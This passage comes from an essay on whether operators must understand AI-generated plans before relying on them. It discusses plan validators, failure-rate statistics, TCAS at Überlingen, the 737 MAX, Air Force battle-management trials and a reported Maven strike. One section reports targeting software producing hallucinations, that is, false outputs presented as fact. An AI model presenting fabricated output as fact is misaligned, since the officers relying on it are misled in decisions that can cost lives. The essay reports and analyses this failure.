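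Rudin's argument applies quite well to plans in one respect. A company with forty delivery vehicles may have thousands of schedules that cost almost the same, and some will keep each driver in one district. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating a set of plans whose cost is within a fixed amount of the best plan's, then choosing the most explicable.

Rudin's argument is less convincing for the planner itself, because a simple rule can do badly on a problem with many possible combinations. A driver with 20 stops can visit them in more than two quintillion orders. Anyone can follow the rule "Always go to the nearest stop", but it can miss the shortest route even with three stops. Suppose they lie along a road, one 2 kilometres west of the depot and the others 1 and 5 kilometres east. A driver following the rule goes to the nearer eastern stop, back to the western one, and then to the far eastern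 one, a total of 11 kilometres. Going west first takes 9. With 20 stops, finding the best order may take a search that nobody could follow step by step.

But the driver needs to understand the route, and can do that without understanding how the planner found it. Requiring a simple planner could therefore reduce performance much more than requiring a readable plan. Rudin accepts that finding a good simple model can take a lot of computing, and the same is true of finding a good readable plan.

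Performance in use can also differ from what a comparison of the software alone would show. MAPGEN's near-optimal plans did the mission little good while operators avoided them, and Tapestry's stores did worse with the model that allocators could interpret.

### When the expected plan is better

All these measurements assume that the planner scores plans correctly, but its scoring can leave out a relevant risk, as it did for Kulkarni and colleagues' delivery robot. The robot had to deliver a drink and an electronic device. In its best-scoring plan, it carried both on one tray, while in the explicable plan it made two trips, because people would worry about the drink spilling on the device. The robot's model did not include that risk, so the second trip appeared to add effort with no benefit.

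Suppose the second trip costs 5, and carrying both together has a 5% chance of ruining a device worth 200. The expected damage is 10, so making two trips saves 5 on average. If the designers had included the risk of a spill, the robot would have made two trips even without accounting for human expectations.

Air traffic software can leave out useful knowledge in the same way. *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution* (Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues, 2021) describes software that finds the shortest or safest path around bad weather for each aircraft but lets them land in the order they arrive. Controllers sometimes prefer to change the order. A light aircraft must stay 6 nautical miles behind a heavy one because of the heavy one's turbulence, while a heavy aircraft needs only 4 miles behind another heavy one, and any aircraft can follow 3 miles behind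 a light one. Four aircraft that alternate between heavy and light, starting with a heavy one, take up 6 + 3 + 6 = 15 miles. Putting the two light ones first reduces this to 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 miles.

The study by Surakitbanharn and colleagues shows how a path can be the best for each aircraft and still waste space at the airport. They interviewed only one controller, so the study can't show how often this happens. Some controllers who changed the optimised advice in MAHALO may also have had reasons that the software did not take into account.

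A plan can surprise an operator because the operator is missing a fact or because the planner's model is, and the formula gives both kinds of surprise the same weight. If the operator has an old map, going east to avoid surprise wastes four units. But if the operator objects to the north route because the ceiling is unstable, east may be the better choice. With a one in ten chance that the ceiling falls on the robot, and a cost of 100 for losing it, the expected cost of going north is 16, not 6. Going east then saves six units on average, although the planner's figures show a loss of four.

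## Can testing and checking take the place of understanding?

An operator who cannot follow a plan may still have good grounds for relying on it. The planner may have succeeded hundreds of times, or a separate program may have checked the plan step by step. The operator would still not know why the planner chose this plan. If such evidence is good enough, operators do nothing wrong by relying on plans they don't understand, and the permission claim is false.

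### Relying on what works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies moods. The philosopher Alex John London uses such cases to defend accurate medical software that nobody can interpret, according to *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023). London argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why. London calls a general preference for simpler software "simply a lethal prejudice" unless such software brings patients some other benefit.

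A convincing explanation can even do harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. They could explain this plan clearly to any patient, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a philosophical basis. They start from reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A child who counts two apples and then two more is justified in believing that there are four, because counting small numbers is reliable, even if the child can't say why it works. Durán and Formanek had already applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), as *computational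 reliabilism*. Durán and Jongsma extend it to medicine. If a program calculates chemotherapy doses and reliably gets them right, staff are justified in trusting the next dose, even though none of them could follow the calculation.

Evidence that software is reliable can come from four sources. Verification and validation check that the software meets its specification and that the specification serves its purpose. Robustness tests show whether the results depend on a questionable assumption in the model. The other two sources are the software's history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

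Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace this evidence. If a second program explains what the dose calculator is doing, staff need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as hard to follow. The obvious reason would be that it has proved reliable. This is a good argument against trusting a language model's account of its own reasoning. It is weaker where people can check the explanation themselves, as they could when the software drew its path through a maze.

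Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about how much testing can replace. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that the pair say their view does not require transparency, but also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) insist that nobody has to examine the algorithm's inner workings, but they expect doctors to know whether its input data are good and whether its output is reasonable. So even on their view, doctors can ignore how the software works but still need some idea of when it fails.

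### From a reliable result to a good decision

Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose reliable software finds that a premature baby has a higher risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe, and the software's accuracy does not settle which doctor is right.

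A risk estimate leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, but a treatment plan already includes that choice. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither the doctor nor the patient can find out what that judgement was. Durán and Jongsma would have the software rank several treatments, with their risks, so that the patient can choose. That would help, though the ranking also depends on someone's view of what matters most. A record of successful treatments cannot show that a plan suits a patient who would define success differently.

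Software can also pass an accurate test of the wrong thing. One program that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide who could go home would have endangered those patients. A reliabilist can reply that the hospital should test the decision, not the prediction, by comparing what happens to patients with and without the program. This is fair, but someone has to understand the program well enough to know that the two tests are different.

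Even a fully accurate program may not lead to good results, because people have to interpret its output. Hatherley and colleagues make this their main objection to London. They add that clinicians may avoid software they can't interpret, but the oncologists in Toronto and the allocators at Tapestry were more willing to use it than this suggests.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, illustrate the problem of interpretation with a real rescue robot, developed in the German project KIARA for hazards such as dirty bombs. The robot makes a map of radiation, which police officers may use when they investigate a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead them if the contamination is not solid. An officer who doesn't know this may conclude that a dangerous room is safe. The same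 map can therefore be part of a reliable process or an unreliable one, depending on whether the officer knows about this limitation.

The remedy is to test the people and the software together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes using the past performance of such teams as one sign of their reliability. Schmidt and Blatt also want independent certifiers to examine both the system and the users' training, because a police officer cannot judge the work of hundreds of programmers. The certifiers would need a description of the main design choices, the problems the developers expect and the steps taken to address them. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, likewise argues that a machine's reliability depends partly on its internal features. On this view, the officer can rely on the map without understanding how it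 works only because someone else understands it.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds to a different problem, raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. If a face-recognition program with an excellent record places one innocent person at the scene of a crime, the error barely changes its success rate. Humphreys thinks such an error can still be serious enough to make the program unreliable. Durán replies that the error may have been bad luck, and that investigators should check by running the program again under similar conditions. If it repeats the error, the cause is probably systematic, and they should look for wrong or missing evidence of the program's reliability.

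Durán's test is of little use for the many planners that always return the same plan for the same problem, because they would repeat almost any error. It also comes too late for an operator who has to decide before anything has gone wrong. That operator needs to know how likely an error is and how bad it would be. A planner that wastes ten minutes in one plan out of a hundred has the same success rate as one that kills someone in one plan out of a hundred. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want the required level of reliability to rise with the stakes. For example, someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays can rely on that memory to skip Friday's queue if a mistake would mean a small fine, but should check the opening hours if it would mean disaster.

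### Why a plan is easier to check than to find

Suppose a robot can choose from ten actions at each step and needs twelve steps to reach its goal. Checking one finished plan takes only twelve steps, but finding a plan means searching among a trillion possible sequences of actions. A good planner avoids trying most of them, though no known method makes the search easy for every problem.

A program that checks plans, called a plan validator, can be far simpler than the planner. It starts with a description of the situation and goes through the plan one action at a time. Before each action, it tests the action's preconditions, which are the facts that must be true for the action to be possible. If they are true, it updates the description with the action's effects and moves on. After the last action, it tests whether the goal has been reached.

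Suppose the rescue robot has to take a medical kit to the survivor. It has one gripper, and a closed fire door blocks the route. A planner proposes four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the kit | The robot is beside the kit, and its gripper is empty | Passes |
| Drive to the fire door | The way to the door is clear | Passes |
| Open the fire door | The robot is at the door, and its gripper is empty | Fails, because the gripper is holding the kit |
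| Drive to the survivor | The door is open | Not reached |

The planner might then have the robot put the kit down before opening the door. Every action is now possible, but the plan fails the goal test because the robot arrives without the kit. The plan passes only if the robot also picks the kit up again before driving on.

An operator with a validator doesn't have to trust the planner to follow the rules, because the check works equally well whether a language model or a stranger wrote the plan. A program that only counted the actions in each step would have caught the flawed currency plan that most people trusted in He and colleagues' experiment.

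A validator can add up a plan's cost, but this doesn't show that the plan is the cheapest. To prove that, a program has to rule out every cheaper plan, which can be as hard as the original search. An operator who only needs a safe and affordable plan can do without this proof.

### What simulation adds

A basic validator treats each action's effects as fixed, while a simulator can also represent how long actions take, how they interfere with each other and how much the results vary. Suppose the robot must reach the survivor within 20 minutes, and the route has two stretches that normally take 8 minutes each. A validator that uses the normal times accepts the plan, with 4 minutes to spare. But suppose each stretch, independently of the other, has a one in five chance of taking 13 minutes. The robot is on time only if neither stretch is slow, and the probability of that is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.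 A simulator that ran the plan a thousand times would show the robot arriving late in about 360 runs.

More realistic simulations usually take longer, so engineers often begin with a simple one. Parjan and Gaines describe how the Onboard Planner's testers first tried their cases on a lightweight program that ran the scheduling algorithm. The testers then used a detailed simulation that ran six times faster than real time, and for some tests they needed copies of the rover's computers.

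Testing a whole system can also reveal that its specification is wrong. The Onboard Planner's developers had intended to let it choose from a longer list of activities only from the second release. When they tested the planner with the rest of the mission's systems, they found that plans lasting several days needed more activities than they had expected, so they moved the feature to the first release. Checking the planner against its original specification would not have revealed this need.

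### What the checks leave out

A validator that uses the planner's description of the building will miss whatever that description leaves out. If it omits the unstable ceiling in the north corridor, the planner will choose the corridor and the validator will approve the plan. In a simulator, the robot will also get through safely every time unless someone has included the ceiling's instability.

The goal can also be incomplete. A validator would have approved a plan for Kulkarni and colleagues' delivery robot to carry the drink and the electronic device on one tray, because both items reach the right place and no rule covers spills.

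Giving the validator its own description of the task makes it less likely to share the planner's mistakes. For example, one engineer could write the planner's map from old floor plans, and another could write the validator's from a recent survey. But both engineers may leave out something that neither thought of. Durán describes how NarxCare, an American program that assesses patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman for seeking too many prescriptions. Some of the prescriptions were for her pets but were recorded under her name. A second program using the same records would probably have flagged her too, whereas a person could have quickly cleared up the mistake by asking her about the prescriptions.

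Operators can add the most to an automated check when they know something the software does not, as Perseverance's drivers did when they adjusted Claude's route around the sand ripples.

### How much a clean record proves

A planner's record can include the effects of hazards that nobody thought to model, since a real ceiling can fall whether or not it is on the map. But a record without failures does not show that the planner never fails. Suppose each plan has the same chance r of failing, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with such a record, statisticians often look for the rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

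(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

Chien reports that the Onboard Planner had carried out 384 plans by September 2025, and that no fault had forced the team to go back to the old way of working. If we count only faults that serious as failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/384, or about 0.8%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone does not rule out a failure in every 130 plans or so. A single failure among the 384 would have raised the bound to about 1.2%.

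The bound depends heavily on what counts as one trial. The Onboard Planner ran 10,688 rounds of scheduling across those 384 plans. If each round were an independent trial, the bound would be about 0.03% per round. But rounds within one plan share the same activities, limits and weather, so a fault that doesn't appear in one round probably won't appear in the next. Even the 384 plans are not fully independent, and the team added new abilities to the planner partway through.

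Very low failure rates need impossibly long records.

| Failure rate to rule out | Plans needed without a failure | Time needed at Perseverance's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About a year and a half |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 15 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 15,000 years |

Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish the failure rates expected of the most critical software in passenger aircraft, around one failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single copy of the software. They also rejected running several separately written programs and assuming that they will not all fail together, because showing that the programs fail independently would take tests of similar length.

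Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Suppose someone has seen a system run for a thousand hours without failing and knows almost nothing else about it. Under a standard way of representing that ignorance, they should give it only an even chance of running another thousand hours without failing.

Simulation can produce a long record much faster, especially if many copies run at once. But three million simulated successes rule out only the failures that the simulator can represent. To establish a very low failure rate, engineers therefore have to study how the system works as well as its test record. Perseverance's developers did some of this when they proved that each part of the scheduling algorithm would always finish. Operators may not need to understand a planner that has been thoroughly tested, but someone on the engineering team still does.

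### When conditions change

The bound of 3/n applies only while the planner faces the same mix of problems. Suppose a planner fails in 0.1% of dry buildings and 10% of flooded ones. If one building in a hundred is flooded, it fails about 0.2% of the time overall. If a wet winter floods half the buildings, the same planner fails about 5% of the time. Operators could not predict this 25-fold increase from its earlier record.

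The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because of a change like this. As Durán describes, part of its guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had always worked. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software had set aside for it. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. Its engineers could have caught the error by checking the software against the new rocket's flight path, but not by observing more successful flights of Ariane 4.

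Some changes are harder to notice. Véliz and colleagues imagine software that has learned to diagnose more serious cancers in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the software may keep sending those patients for surgery they don't need. The surgery appears to succeed, so the software's record looks no worse. They think only a randomised trial would reveal the mistake.

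Durán suggests that people suspend their trust when conditions change and restore it once the old conditions return or somebody has adapted the software. For example, a face-recognition program that works well on bare faces may become unreliable when people start wearing masks. The advice is sensible, but the operator has to know which conditions matter. Masks are easy to notice, but few people would have thought to ask about the size of a number in Ariane's guidance software.

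A planner's record can also go out of date when the operators change how they work. If they have been correcting the planner's mistakes, its good results are partly due to them. Suppose it produces 20 bad plans in a thousand and the operators catch 15, so the record shows five failures. If the operators stop checking because of this record, the number of failures will rise to 20 in a thousand.

### When is a plan worth studying?

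Operators who could study a plan still have to decide whether it is worth their time. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it shows what the decision depends on. Studying a plan pays if

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + c.

The left side is the average loss the operator prevents by catching bad plans. The right side is the average loss from rejecting good plans, plus the loss from doing the study.

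| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the plan is bad | 0.02 or 0.005 |
| d | Share of bad plans that study catches | 0.5 |
| L | Loss avoided by catching a bad plan | 1,000 |
| f | Share of good plans that study leads the operator to reject | 0.1 |
| M | Loss from rejecting a good plan | 20 |
| c | Cost of the study | 5 |

If 2% of plans are bad, studying a plan prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 and adds an average loss of 0.98 × 0.1 × 20 + 5 = 6.96, so it is worthwhile. If only 0.5% of plans are bad, study prevents an average loss of 2.5 and adds one of 6.99, so the operator would do better to approve the plan without studying it. The loss prevented equals the loss added when about 1.4% of plans are bad.

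For this operator, a clean record could be enough. After about 215 plans without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate falls below 1.4%, and study is probably no longer worth its cost. If a bad plan cost 100,000 instead of 1,000, study would be worth its cost unless fewer than about one plan in 7,000 were bad. Showing that the failure rate is that low would take more than 21,000 plans without a failure. So a clean record can replace study when mistakes are fairly inexpensive, but few planners will ever have a long enough record when mistakes are very expensive.

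Study is also less worthwhile if it makes operators reject too many good plans, as it seems to have done at Tapestry. If f is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the cost of study rises to 12.84, and study is no longer worthwhile even when 2% of plans are bad. The display experiments suggest that showing operators more of a planner's reasoning often lowers f, and sometimes c, but has little effect on d. This can lower the cost of study without making study much better at preventing disasters.

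A validator changes which parts of a plan are worth studying. Suppose 20 plans in a thousand are bad and the validator catches 16 of them. Four of the remaining 984 plans are bad, or about 0.4%. At that rate, studying each plan in full prevents an average loss of about 2 and still costs about 7. But the four remaining faults probably involve things that the validator's rules leave out, such as the ceiling. If the operator asks only about those things, the study might cost 1 and lead to the rejection of just 2% of good plans, which brings its total cost to about 1.4. If it still catches half of the bad plans, it prevents more loss than it costs.

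The model leaves out several practical considerations. It treats d as fixed, but operators who rarely see a bad plan may check less carefully and catch fewer. It also considers each plan separately, but an operator who studies today's plan may learn something about when the planner fails, which could make studying it worthwhile even if the benefit for today's plan alone doesn't justify the effort. Finally, the model omits what operators owe to other people. If a patient is entitled to know why she is getting one treatment and not another, her doctor has to find out even when the planner's record is excellent.

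## What happens when there is no time to understand the plan?

Operators can choose to study a plan only if they have time. The pilots of two airliners on a collision course may have less than forty seconds. Airlines train them to follow an anti-collision system's advice at once, without knowing how the system chose it, and this has made flying safer. Armed forces are now testing software that plans attacks in under a minute, but not all the reasons that make it sensible for pilots to obey their system apply to this software.

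### How TCAS keeps aircraft apart

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a device on large airliners that works independently of air traffic control. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet for TCAS users, the device sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their distance, direction and height from the replies. It then divides the distance to another aircraft by the speed at which the two are closing to estimate the time until their closest approach. If they are 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots, that time is 7.1/710 of an hour, or 36 seconds.

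TCAS first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb", which is in effect a plan with one step. Two aircraft that both climb may still collide, so their TCAS units coordinate. The first unit to detect the threat chooses a direction, say up, and sends a message that restricts the other unit to downward advice. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher identification number reverses its choice.

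TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots will begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. A standard climb is 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, so a pilot who spends another 15 seconds working out whether the advice makes sense loses 375 feet of separation. According to the FAA, safety studies found that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. It also causes a few that would not otherwise happen, but pilots have no reliable way to recognise those cases in time. They may disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and are sure they can avoid it.

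### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone while a colleague rested. Technical work had disabled the main telephone system and a visual warning of conflicts, and the controller was busy with a late arrival at another airport. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

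| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
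| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend when they received TCAS advice to climb. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out the advice, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

The BFU could not determine why the instructor chose to descend. He may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, or doubted that TCAS could override them. He may also not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advice. Following the controller would be reasonable if TCAS were just a second source of conflicting advice. But a pilot who knows that the other crew has probably been advised to descend can see that descending is extremely dangerous. Pilots can learn in a classroom,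 years earlier, that TCAS gives the two aircraft opposite advice, and they do not need to know how it chose the direction.

The Tupolev's pilots had taken a course on TCAS but had never practised using it in a simulator. Their aircraft's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The crew therefore had two conflicting instructions, no time to check either, and no clear rule about which to follow. The BFU thinks they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first, so the accident is poor evidence that people refuse advice they do not understand.

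According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS priority over controllers in November 2003. The airline association IATA now states in its guidance that pilots must follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Engineers also changed TCAS so that it could more easily reverse its advice when one crew does the opposite of its advisory. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), who helped to design its successor, write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that such a reversal would have prevented the Überlingen collision.

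### How often pilots comply

Pilots do not always follow the rule. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories in a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace. By the strictest measure, pilots were following 38% of them correctly after eight seconds and 55% after twelve. A second method, which allowed for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change direction, gave 55% and 54%. About another 30% of pilots moved in the right direction, but too slowly. Compliance with advisories to climb or descend never exceeded 33% by either method.

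The study did not examine the pilots' reasons, but a survey of 3,800 pilots did. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, from the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, reports that the pilots surveyed had not followed 15% of advisories (another EUROCONTROL estimate is about 11%). In 45% of the cases where surveyed pilots had not followed an advisory, the main reason was that they could see the other aircraft. These figures for advisories not followed are probably lower than the radar figures because a pilot who responds slowly may still count the advisory as followed.

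A pilot who can see the other aircraft may be right that there is no danger. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that about half of the advisories recorded in the United States over several years involved aircraft whose pilots were safely keeping 500 feet apart by sight. But both crews at Überlingen had seen the other aircraft, and neither could judge its distance in the dark. Like the allocators at Tapestry, some pilots seem to overrule advice because they think they understand the situation better than the software does, not because they find the software hard to understand.

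More practice might help. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots train only about 30% of the time for some of the harder advisories, such as those that take them through the other aircraft's altitude. Another remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, using a function that Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends.

### From written rules to a table of numbers

Even the engineers no longer understood all of TCAS. They had written and adjusted its rules by hand over many years, and *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) describes some as "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost." TCAS's successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Each second, the system estimates where both aircraft are and how they are moving, then uses the table to find the best advice for that state. Kochenderfer and colleagues write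 that the table may need as many as 10 million states.

A computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each state s, it finds the action a with the lowest expected cost:

J(s) = minimum over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)].

Here c is the immediate cost of the action, P is the probability that it leads to state s′, and J(s′) is the expected cost from then on. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1,000 and an alert has a cost of 10. If the chance of a collision is 3% without an alert and 0.5% with advice to climb, the expected cost is 30 for staying silent and 10 + 5 = 15 for giving the advice, so the table's entry is "climb". If the chances are 0.8% and 0.1%, the expected costs are 8 and 11, so the system gives no alert.

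No pilot could follow this calculation across millions of states, and some of its results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. In a simplified version, the system sometimes delayed its advice when two aircraft were at nearly the same height. Waiting to see which aircraft ended up higher made the system less likely to have to reverse its advice.

But people can understand and question the penalties and probabilities that produce the table, and they can test its advice. Kochenderfer and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They also simulated typical encounters, mistakes by pilots and controllers, and rare situations that are very hard to resolve. Experts reviewed the results and asked for changes in six rounds. In these early tests, ACAS X had a 47% lower risk of collision than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts.

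ACAS X did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it issued 38% more advisories than TCAS. The designers had not included these approaches in the model they used to build the table. Testing revealed the omission because the real encounters and some of the simulations included such approaches.

To make the advice acceptable to pilots, the designers also tried to avoid reversals and unnecessary altitude crossings, which might confuse pilots or make them distrust the system. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) describe this as a separate stage of tuning, after the work on safety and on reducing alerts. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues identified the positions and movements in which the advice is safe under stated assumptions,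 and proved the result mathematically. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for the airliner version in 2018.

TCAS had also gone through trials in ordinary service. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew with it for about 900 hours with its displays hidden from the pilots, while observers judged its advice. Five years later, pilots could see and act on the advice for about 1,200 hours, and they filled in a questionnaire after each alert.

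### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents also had little time, but they faced software that was already moving the aircraft. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

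A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely without knowing that MCAS existed. So pilots could survive the fault without understanding its cause, if they found the right switches in time. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) notes that the official guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

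After the first accident, Boeing disclosed MCAS, and Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots about the switches that could stop it. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. The electric motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died. Disclosure was not enough, because the fault had created conditions that made the remedy very hard to carry out.

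| | TCAS | MCAS before the first accident |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | In manuals, with alerts in the cockpit | Not in the pilots' manual |
| Training | Courses, often with simulator practice | None |
| Protection from errors | Controllers and pilots also watch for traffic | One sensor could trigger it |
| If the pilot does nothing | The aircraft stays on its course | The system keeps pushing the nose down |
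| Override | The pilot flies differently | The pilot must recognise the fault and switch off a motor |

TCAS and MCAS both had a narrow task, so a narrow task alone does not make it safe to rely on software without understanding it. The consequences of a mistake also depended on whether the pilot or the software moved the aircraft. A pilot can ignore bad advice from TCAS, but a wrong command from MCAS moved the aircraft until somebody stopped it. Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in the United States in 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often it could act. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

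### Attack plans in under a minute

The US Air Force has been testing software that proposes *courses of action*, which specify what forces to use against a target, by what route and in what order. In 2025 it ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the second, a two-week event in Las Vegas that brought together battle managers and software developers.

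In that experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and created 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. The Air Force rated the software about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

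Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70% are valid, 90 of those 300 are not, and an officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to check all 300. More options are therefore useful only if something reliable narrows them down. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports hallucinations, which are false outputs that an AI system presents as fact.

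The third experiment produced better results. The U.S. Air Force reports that AI systems took less than a minute to generate courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, time and routes, and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard. These figures compare the best system with typical people, so they overstate the advantage of an average system. The difference is still large, and a commander who could choose between the two would have good reason to start with the system's plans.

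If the errors were independent, a commander who carried out ten of the best system's plans without checking them would still have about a one in four chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of carrying out at least one that was not viable. A viable plan can also be wrong to carry out, for example if an aircraft has the fuel, route and weapons to attack a building that nobody should attack.

### Maven and the school in Minab

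In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, an AI-assisted system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in June 2026.

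The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, the public cannot tell whether the software proposed the school as a target, what information it used, or how long anyone studied the target before approving it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, but this does not show that anyone had only 86 seconds to decide, because many people may have worked at once and staff may have prepared some targets long before the war.

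If the officials are right about the outdated intelligence, an explanation of the plan might not have helped, because software can accurately cite an outdated record. If a database still lists a school as part of a military base, an officer needs a recent photograph or a warning from someone who knows the building, and enough time to act on it.

### What people can settle in advance

Engineers can work out most of what needs to be understood in advance when the situations are similar enough to test and everyone agrees on the goal. When two airliners converge, for example, everyone already agrees that they should avoid a collision. Designers can spend years debating how heavily to penalise false alarms, and pilots can learn on the ground what the other crew will do and when to disregard the system's advice. This preparation works only if the system's information is good enough at the time,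 or if people can recognise that it isn't in time to take over.

Testing targeting software in advance cannot establish that a particular building will be empty when a strike takes place, or that a school has not moved into it. Certifiers can check that the software uses its records correctly, but someone still has to check the record itself shortly before the strike. People may also disagree about how much danger to civilians an attack can justify, and a high rate of viable plans does not resolve that disagreement.

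The source of the time pressure matters too. The crews of two aircraft closing at 710 knots cannot choose how long to think. Because a building does not move, commanders can decide how quickly to attack it unless they have some other reason to hurry. If software drafts the plan in one minute instead of 19, an officer can spend five minutes checking recent images and still finish 13 minutes sooner.

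## What do laws and regulators require operators to understand?

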